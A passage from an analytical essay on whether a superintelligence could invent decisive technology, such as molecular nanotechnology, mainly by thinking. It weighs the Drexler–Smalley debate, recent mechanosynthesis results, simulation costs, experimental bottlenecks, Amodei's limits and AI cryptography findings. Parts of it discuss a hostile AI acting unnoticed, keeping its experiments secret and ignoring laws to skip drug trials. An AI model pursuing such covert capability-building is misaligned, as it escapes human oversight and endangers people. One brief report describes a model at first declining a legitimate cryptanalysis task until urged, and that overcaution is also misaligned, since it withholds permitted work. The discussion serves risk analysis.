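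The margin protects the conclusion against some mistakes. If the crystal turned out to be ten times weaker than Freitas thought, the vessel would still use only a tenth of its strength. But the margin doesn't help if nobody can make the crystal. Flaws weaken materials like diamond, so the calculation assumes a nearly perfect wall, and making one would probably require the atom-by-atom manufacturing that the design was meant to illustrate. Freitas also had to assume that the pumps and sensors would work and that the body would tolerate the device. He had some evidence about tolerance, because some medical devices already have diamond-like coatings.

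### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first was that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to control several atoms at once, and its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky to release the atoms that bonded to them.

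The two men debated the matter in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, published in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler replied that his proposals neither included nor needed such fingers. A machine would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes.

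Smalley agreed that a machine using enzymes could do precise chemistry, but he said it would need water. It could not make anything that is unstable in water, and living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. He argued that a machine using something like an enzyme that worked without water would rely on a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

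Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Controlling the molecules' positions would do much of what an enzyme does, by lining them up correctly and keeping them away from anything else they might react with. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position or the molecules, or choose to make something else. He believed well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

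In his final letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". During a reaction, all the nearby atoms have to move in the right way, and a robot arm controls only a few of those motions. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

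Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's objection about reliable reactions was better. Drexler had supporting calculations but no experiments, and Smalley was relying on his experience as a chemist, without proof that the list of reliable reactions had to be short.

Official reviews did not settle the question either. Open Philanthropy reports that the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of the systems he proposed. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only two pages, and seems to have been discussing Drexler's earlier and looser proposals.

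### Trying it on diamond

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a project in the early 2000s to build one of these factories. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, and then run many such operations in parallel. They hoped to finish those stages by 2023 and have commercial factories by 2030.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated what became of the project. The title refers to a phrase of Yudkowsky's for tiny machines with diamond-like structures, and titotal is the pseudonym of a physicist who simulates matter at this scale. Nearly all the project's publications turned out to be theoretical. One described a simulated tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave it there. The pair bonded to the surface easily. But when the tool withdrew, it tended to take the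 pair with it, because that required less energy than leaving it behind. The transfer failed in four out of five simulations when germanium atoms held the pair, and in every one when silicon atoms did. Later work by the project predicted that the germanium tool would succeed every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools would stick together if they touched.

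Only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few blurred images. The team's microscope scanned the surface with a tip that had to be atomically sharp. Researchers can often repair a tip damaged on silicon by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Theorists could hardly have foreseen this problem. The team turned to silicon and built an atomic-scale switch that a tip could flip mechanically.

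titotal did not dismiss the whole field. Researchers had pushed single atoms around on surfaces since 1990, chemists had won a Nobel Prize for molecular machines in 2016, and biologists could fold DNA into boxes and other shapes. But nobody had used a microscope tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed that factories like Drexler's would take at least 60 years, if they were possible at all.

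### Replies to titotal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that the rate of human research didn't matter and asked whether a million superintelligences could do the work in a few years. He gave an 80% chance that a general-purpose factory made of diamond-like material is possible in principle, while titotal put it between zero and 10%. Kokotajlo raised his figure to 95% if the factory could use any material. With other materials allowed, titotal was also more than 95% confident, but only in the much weaker claim that something could copy itself and be more impressive than bacteria.

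Kokotajlo's "wild guess" was a 50% chance that superintelligences would produce some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory, and only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. titotal expected experiments to slow the AIs down, because people in laboratories would work at a human pace and an automated laboratory would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with a country's cooperation could build one in a year or two. He admitted that his numbers were made up, and said that titotal's were too.

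Another participant, Muireall, pointed out that giving up diamond makes precise assembly harder, because machines need stiff parts to put molecules exactly where they should go. With softer materials, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs other machinery to repair and recycle its parts, as a living cell does. Allowing any material therefore makes it more likely that some kind of factory is possible, but less likely that it would far outperform biology.

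Yudkowsky joined the discussion that November, writing that he had mostly started saying "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid" because the older word made people worry that nobody knew how to assemble diamond mechanically. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are strong and occur in a huge range of materials. The new wording avoids the difficulties particular to diamond, but it also makes the proposed technology less specific and harder to test.

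### Results on silicon

Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has mechanically placed a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface, a step titotal had described as having proved too hard. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the work.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope measures the tiny current between a surface and a sharp tip. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement by using molecules on a surface as the tips. They scattered tall molecules on one piece of silicon and brought a second, flat-topped piece close to them. Each molecule can also give atoms to the flat surface or take them away. The team used this method to remove a single hydrogen atom mechanically, without applying a voltage.

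In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with silicon covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a reactive site. They moved a molecule carrying two carbon atoms towards the site in steps of a twentieth of a nanometre until a bond formed, then pulled the molecule away. The carbon pair landed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also made chains of four carbon atoms by attaching new pairs to ones already on the surface, which succeeded in 84% to 92% of attempts. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs.

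The molecule that carries the carbon resembles the tool in the project's old simulations, because in both, germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms on a small diamond-like cage. So theoretical work that titotal had judged useless for building a factory was closer to being practical than it looked in 2023, although these experiments used silicon instead of diamond.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how often the fingers stick. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. The carbon's bond to the tool has a calculated strength of 5.21 electron volts, almost the same as the 5.18 calculated for its bond to the silicon. Blue and colleagues then made a similar tool with carbon in place of the germanium, which raised the strength of the tool's bond to the carbon it carried to 5.49 electron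 volts. That tool kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above.

Smalley was right that stickiness is a serious problem, but chemists can adjust it by redesigning the tool and preparing the surface. His prediction that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction did not hold for these reactions. His "very, very short list" is consistent with the results so far, since the papers demonstrate only a few operations: removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms.

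Supporters differ about how much the experiments settle. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* includes a biographical note on Damian Allis, a scientist at the company, that credits the experiments with resolving the question of feasibility. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary, claims only that they begin to answer whether reliable mechanical control of reactions is possible outside the water-based chemistry of living things. This more modest claim is easier to defend, especially because the company hopes to sell the technology and has not published its underlying data.

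The X contains only 18 carbon atoms, while Freitas's blood cell would contain 18 billion atoms. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, nine steps all succeed about half the time, and a hundred all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Even with one error per billion steps, a blood cell built one atom at a time would contain about 18 errors. Correcting mistakes along the way would help, and Blue and colleagues showed a simple form of this by removing a misplaced silicon atom. Speed is another problem. Cowie and colleagues' published success rates cover 351 operations, which one of Drexler's devices would complete in less than a thousandth of a second. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) concludes that Drexler's vision "remains far from reality".

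AI has started to take over some of the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. titotal had expected machine learning to help with this kind of task, but thought that preparing samples and working out why an experiment had failed would still slow researchers down.

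### Is nanotechnology only a lower bound?

Proponents say very little depends on this dispute, since Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology only as a lower bound. The designs are also deliberately cautious. *Nanosystems* describes computers made of sliding diamond rods because these were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronic ones. Four years later, Drexler and Merkle analysed a more advanced computer that would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. *Nanosystems* also sketched a robot arm with millions of atoms, and a later design needed only 2,596.

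Ruling out one technology does not rule out the rest, but a technology sets a lower bound on what an AI could do only if it can be built. If nobody could ever build Drexler's factories, proponents would have to use living cells as the lower bound instead, which certainly exist but are much less powerful than the machines in *Nanosystems*. Proponents could still say that something decisive may be possible, but they would have lost their reason for expecting it to be at least as powerful as nanotechnology.

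Critics add that the best-studied example is evidence about the rest. This is reasonable if proponents chose the example because it seemed especially likely to work. Suppose their judgement about future technology is either good or poor, and we start with even odds. If it is good, their favourite example has a 60% chance of being feasible, and if it is poor, a 5% chance. Learning that the example is impossible would then lower the probability that their judgement is good to

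$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.95}\approx 30\%$$

We should then also have less confidence in their opinions about technologies that nobody can check.

The effect is smaller if they chose the example because detailed analysis of it was available, as Yudkowsky says he did, since the easiest technology to analyse isn't necessarily the most promising.

The reason for a failure matters even more. Moriarty's team had trouble repairing microscope tips on diamond, which hardly affects the chances of a technology that uses proteins. But the team discovered the trouble only by running the experiment, after theorists had spent years on the design. If most new machinery has problems that only experiments reveal, many routes share a cause of failure, or at least of delay. This would matter much less for routes that rely on software or persuasion.

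Nobody has shown that nanotechnology is impossible. Critics who would count its failure against the general argument should also count the successes of 2026 as slight evidence for that argument. The evidence is only slight because placing a few atoms is a small part of building a factory.

The record of predictions gives critics firmer support. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. These were forecasts of human progress, so their failure does not refute the claim that a superintelligence could do the work faster. But both men badly underestimated the practical difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that inventing such technology is mostly a matter of thinking and that the testing need not take long. That claim also depends on judging the practical difficulties correctly.

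## Could an AI find a workable design mainly by thinking?

If a superintelligence could invent things by thought alone, it could work very fast, and people might notice nothing until it had finished. Nielsen describes three barriers that could prevent it from inventing this way. With an *intellectual barrier*, the right idea or calculation is too hard even for a superintelligence. With a *resource barrier*, the discovery takes equipment or money the AI lacks. With an *experimental barrier*, the AI needs facts it can learn only by observing or testing something.

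Scientists usually object that experiments are necessary. Nielsen agrees that some people worried about AI have naively supposed that a superintelligence could speed up all of science by "just thinking". But he argues that the need for experiments slows some fields much more than others.

### Accurate theories and historical accidents

Thought goes furthest where people already have an accurate theory. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could travel in space, 41 years before one got there. His equation relates a rocket's mass with fuel to its mass without:

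$$\frac{m_{\text{full}}}{m_{\text{empty}}} = e^{\Delta v/v_e}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket has to gain and $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to weigh about 12 times as much full as empty, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, the ratio would be about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell without an experiment that liquid fuel might work and gunpowder would not. Other people still needed four decades to build the rocket. Epoch AI, a research group, admits that it picked examples that suit its case.

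Thinking alone would reveal much less about the human body. Nielsen imagines someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, and argues that this person still couldn't do much medicine, because our bodies depend on accidents of evolution, ancestry and upbringing. They might work out from theory that DNA is possible, but they would have to observe people to learn that we are made with it. Observation is also needed to understand the climate, psychology, much of astronomy and even a lump of silicon, whose electrical properties depend on impurities that can't be predicted from theory.

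An AI that had read the scientific literature would already know many of these accidental facts. In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a forum discussion from 2026, one participant argues that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so further experiments mostly save computation. Others reply that the laws don't supply a starting point, and that you need to know what a dog is before you can say anything useful about it. They end up disagreeing about how much a superintelligence would have to find out beyond what humans have already recorded. Nobody in the discussion has a way to measure that, and the answer presumably varies by technology.

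Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have invented nuclear weapons just by thinking. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun alone would have made enormous explosions seem possible, because nobody could explain what powered it. Nielsen accepts that very clever people can sometimes deduce a surprising amount from little evidence. But designing a bomb takes much more than suspecting that a large source of energy exists, and nobody in 1800 could have inferred from the Sun's brightness that uranium nuclei split.

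### The cost of calculation

Even with an accurate theory, a calculation can be too large to do exactly. The *band gap* of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. Physicists know the equation that governs it, the Schrödinger equation, but they can't solve it exactly for real materials because every electron affects all the others. On a grid with $K$ points in each of three directions, a full description of $N$ electrons takes about $K^{3N}$ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. With only ten points in each direction, describing them takes about $10^{84}$ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

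Physicists use approximations instead. A quick one, called LDA, treats each electron as moving through evenly spread electrons, and it often gives band gaps less than half their true size. A more accurate method, called GW, is much slower, and even its most rigorous version has been off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

The cost of LDA grows as $N^3$ and the cost of GW as $N^4$. Suppose that a supercomputer with 128 processor cores takes one minute to run LDA on 100 electrons, and 100 minutes to run GW. Larger calculations would then take:

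| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The energy limits discussed earlier allow computers about three million times as efficient as today's. With that much more computing power, the 19,000-year calculation would take a little over two days. But in the original 100 minutes, the improved computer could handle only about 4,200 electrons, because the fourth root of three million is about 42. A machine with millions of atoms would still be far too big for this method.

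These figures apply to existing methods. Nobody knows how accurate a fast method could be, so a superintelligence might find a much better one, or there might be none to find. Inventors can also avoid designs that are hard to predict, as Drexler did when he chose sliding rods for his computers. They can use rough simulations to discard most candidates, use better simulations to discard most of the rest, and make only the last few. This reduces the number of experiments, but some are still needed.

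Machine learning has made some of these calculations much faster. In 2025 Meta and its partners released the results of more than 100 million calculations on molecules that used density functional theory, the family of methods that includes LDA. Neural networks trained on such data can produce nearly the same results about 10,000 times faster, but they also reproduce the original method's errors. The same year, Microsoft researchers tried to improve the accuracy with Skala, a version of the theory in which a neural network supplies the approximate part. They trained it on much more exact calculations, and for small molecules it predicts the energy that holds the atoms together to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry. Accuracy on small molecules doesn't mean Skala can predict the behaviour of a large machine, or even the band gap of an arbitrary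 crystal.

Protein folding shows that an AI can sometimes solve a problem even when calculating the answer exactly would take too much computing power. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins without computers the size of planets. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes accurately with ordinary computers and without calculating the physics exactly. But it needed the results of many earlier experiments. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures, nearly all of which scientists had worked out in laboratories over half a century.

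Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a similar pattern across science. The clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with plentiful, well-organised data, and less often in those with the most sophisticated physical models. For example, the AI system Aardvark Weather replaced the whole chain of calculations used in conventional weather forecasting. Weather systems can train on decades of daily observations. An AI designing a new kind of machine would have no observations of it, so it would have to rely on data about the machine's parts or on simulations accurate enough to stand in for observations.

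### Equipment and computing time

Nielsen illustrates the resource barrier with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted decades before they found it. However clever they were, they still had to build an enormous accelerator to find it, although their cleverness helped them build better detectors, which probably reduced the cost.

Thinking also takes resources. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every simulation and call to an AI model uses time, energy and money. Even when reasoning is abundant, a research system has to choose which ideas to pursue long before any reach a laboratory.

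How much of a barrier this is depends on the technology, and Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has studied how hard particular technologies would be for an AI to develop. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks people have examined how capable such AIs might become much more carefully than how hard such technologies would be to develop.

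It proposes choosing one technology, stating assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and what tools they have, and then estimating how long the job would take. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in size within weeks. The method can't be used on a technology nobody has described. But if it showed that a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, much smarter ones presumably could too.

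### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement to their book. They accept that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

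In general, if thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of a project and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and becomes 10,000 times faster, the project finishes only about ten times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other 10% would shrink too, because a better thinker needs fewer and quicker experiments. It might realise that existing data already contains the answer, or find a faster test. It could combine several experiments into one, even if their results were then hard to separate, or run many cheap, unreliable tests at once. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its best guesses is right.

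Running many unreliable tests works well if their errors are independent. If each test gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority result of 101 tests is right about 98% of the time. This approach works badly if the tests share an error. For example, if a drug affects mice differently from people, testing it on more mice won't reveal the difference.

Some experiments must also be done in order, because each depends on the result of the one before. If a project needs $m$ rounds of length $t$, it takes at least $m \times t$, however many laboratories work on it. For example, if cells must grow for two weeks in each round, 20 rounds take at least 40 weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ways to reduce $m$ or $t$, and support their suggestions mainly with examples from history.

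Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which they say went eight years without a test on new data. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that its gravity bent their light as the theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was correct. It explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

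The wait was eight years only if we count from 1911, and Einstein's 1911 prediction was wrong. He calculated about half the bending of light that he derived from the finished theory in 1915. Astronomers planned to check the prediction during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War prevented it, and a good measurement would have contradicted him. Einstein corrected the mistake by thinking, without any measurement of the bending, which partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But one of the best physicists in history, reasoning from mostly sound principles, had first got an answer that was wrong by a factor of two.

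The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier also had mixed results when he reasoned about orbits. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune very near the place he had calculated. In 1859 he explained a drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, later called Vulcan, doesn't exist. His reasoning was much the same both times, and astronomers needed telescope observations to discover that it had failed the second time. A superintelligence might have thought of general relativity, which does explain the drift, as well as Vulcan, but it would have needed some reason to prefer one to the other.

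Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). If it did, and nothing from later years had leaked into its training, that would be strong evidence that the data available in 1911 was enough. It would also help to know how many false theories the AI had found equally convincing. Success would be much weaker evidence that existing data is enough in biology, where the missing facts are mostly historical accidents. If a present-day system failed, that would be only weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too.

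Yudkowsky and Soares use satellite navigation as an example of avoiding a test by preparing for both answers. They say the engineers gave the GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, on a test satellite in 1977, the engineers included a correction for relativity that they could switch on. They ran the clock without it for about 20 days, found that it drifted by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then turned the correction on. So they still did the experiment, but after launch. Preparing for both answers is easy when there is only one question, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a design that works for all of them may be impossible.

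The Human Genome Project is their example of people removing bottlenecks. They note that it finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the last two years. The cost of sequencing one person's genome later fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 twenty years later. But the project still took 13 years. Its purpose was to collect data, and the researchers' ingenuity made the measurements faster and cheaper but didn't replace them. Biologists also couldn't tell from the finished sequence what most of the genes did.

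*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) provides some direct evidence about AI. In its experiments, AI systems had to discover an artificial law relating three variables by choosing what to measure. The law had a narrow feature that early measurements could easily miss. Systems that missed it settled on smooth curves that fitted all their data and were simpler than the true law. Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions in the relevant range. Nothing in the early data pointed to the feature, so better reasoning about that data would not have revealed it, but better judgement about where to measure would have helped a great deal. The result therefore gives some support to both sides.

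### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between these two. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks how much difference their intelligence would make. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he thinks extra intelligence is similarly unhelpful when something else is in short supply. He lists five things that might be:

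- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- data
- predictability, since some systems are chaotic
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of these limits. He predicts AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, because a few discoveries drive most of the progress and many of them could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

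People have criticised this from both directions. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress on the grounds that human failings and legal restrictions are bigger obstacles than Amodei thinks. A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he describes.

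Amodei went further in a later interview, quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. He spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. One commenter calls this extremely overconfident, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from today's data. Another points out that people differ greatly in ability even though their brains all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts. It would be surprising if greater intelligence stopped being useful just above the level of the most capable people.

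That argument is a good reason to expect minds much better than ours, but it doesn't show that they could do without experiments. More importantly, Amodei's view is hard to apply here because he was writing about an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. He says in the same interview that an AI that didn't care about humans might go to Mars and build its own automated factories. Of his five limits, human constraints would restrain a hostile AI much less, but the other four would apply in full. A hostile AI would probably also have to keep its experiments secret, unlike the AI Amodei describes.

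Even on his estimate that AI could fit 50 years of biology into five, a superintelligence could discover things in that time that nobody alive has thought of. But people would have years to see that science was speeding up, and they could study and copy many of the discoveries.

### What scientists report today

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's work. The researchers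 recruited participants through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

Other recent work describes the same bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects formal subjects to speed up first because computers can check the results automatically. AI has indeed made its most striking discoveries in mathematics and cryptography. Robots could do some of the checking in other subjects, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

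*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. This is good evidence about how people use AI in 2026, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because AI is still doing only a small part of what a superintelligence would do. A backlog of untested hypotheses might also mean that today's AI systems are bad at telling which ideas will work.

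*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) provides some evidence on this question. It tested whether AI agents could work out the mechanism behind existing observations. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 23 points below the reference answers on easy tasks and 32 points below on hard ones. OpenAI has since released stronger models. A system with much better judgement would need to test fewer ideas, but it would still need to test some.

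Drug development shows how long a test can take after the design is finished. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug it developed with generative AI. The company says it usually takes about 13 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. The trial is conventional and will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and the company hopes for approval in September 2030, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

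Of those four years, finding enough patients takes about 26 months, treating the last of them takes 12, and analysis and approval take about ten. Thinking faster would do little to shorten the 12 months, because the disease progresses slowly and doctors need time to see whether the drug helps. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a large effect is much quicker to detect. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. An AI that ignored the law could skip the approval, and perhaps much of the search for willing patients. To shorten the year of treatment, it would need an early sign that reliably predicted the result, and it could confirm that the sign was reliable only by comparing it with what later happened to patients.

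## What have AI systems already found that human experts had missed?

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had a computer design an electronic circuit by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. It could use 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip but no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the signal. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the method. The program began with 50 random arrangements of the cells, tested each on the chip, and bred the next 50 from the best ones with random changes. After about 5,000 generations it had produced a circuit that could distinguish the two tones.

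Thompson found it hard to explain how the circuit worked. A few cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. These cells presumably affected the rest of the circuit through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields. The chip's makers had designed the cells as on-off switches, but the evolved circuit relied on their other physical properties. It worked less well on another part of the same chip or at temperatures more than a few degrees from those of the original tests.

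Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), they report that some of the successful circuits didn't oscillate. They had become radio receivers, which used the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, then amplified them.

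Neither program understood electronics, so even blind search can find physical effects that a designer has not considered. These effects were all consistent with known physics. The programs found them by testing every candidate on real hardware. A simulation that treated the cells as perfect switches would never have found Thompson's circuit. His program ran about 250,000 tests of about five seconds each, which took roughly two weeks.

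### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some of the clearest discoveries by modern AI systems are in cryptography. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the American standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and HAWK had not been deployed.

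The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise the project. Earlier papers had proved that an attack would be possible if HAWK had a certain mathematical feature in a usable form, but nobody had found out whether it did. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second copy made it work.

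Human experts also find such flaws late. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers found an attack that completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result therefore shows that an AI can do what excellent cryptographers do, cheaply and with little expert help. It does not show that an AI can find things they never could.

Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the standard method of encrypting data, which scrambles a message in ten or more rounds. Cryptographers often study weakened versions, and the model found a way to speed up the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version by 200 to 800 times, though the attack is still completely impractical. At first the model wouldn't try, because it judged progress on such a heavily studied cipher impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. It had learned this mistaken pessimism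 from experts during training, along with their knowledge.

The model found this attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because running it on a computer would show whether it worked. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two results very different in quality.

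A more consequential discovery followed in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found flaws in cryptographic methods now in use on the internet. The companies had worked independently, using models they had not released. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, and "have always existed". The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. They are withholding their methods, but they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

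People trust a cipher largely because many clever people have tried and failed to break it. Critics of the argument from undiscovered technology often reason similarly, pointing out that experts have looked for a technology and found nothing. The December announcement shows how quickly such evidence can lose its value when a better searcher arrives, but it is not evidence of how many hidden weaknesses exist in other fields. A cipher is also unusually convenient to attack, because an attacker with the right idea needs only a computer to confirm it.

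### Two conjectures

Computers can also check mathematical proofs if someone writes them in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used of these languages, and a small program in it called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the ones before.

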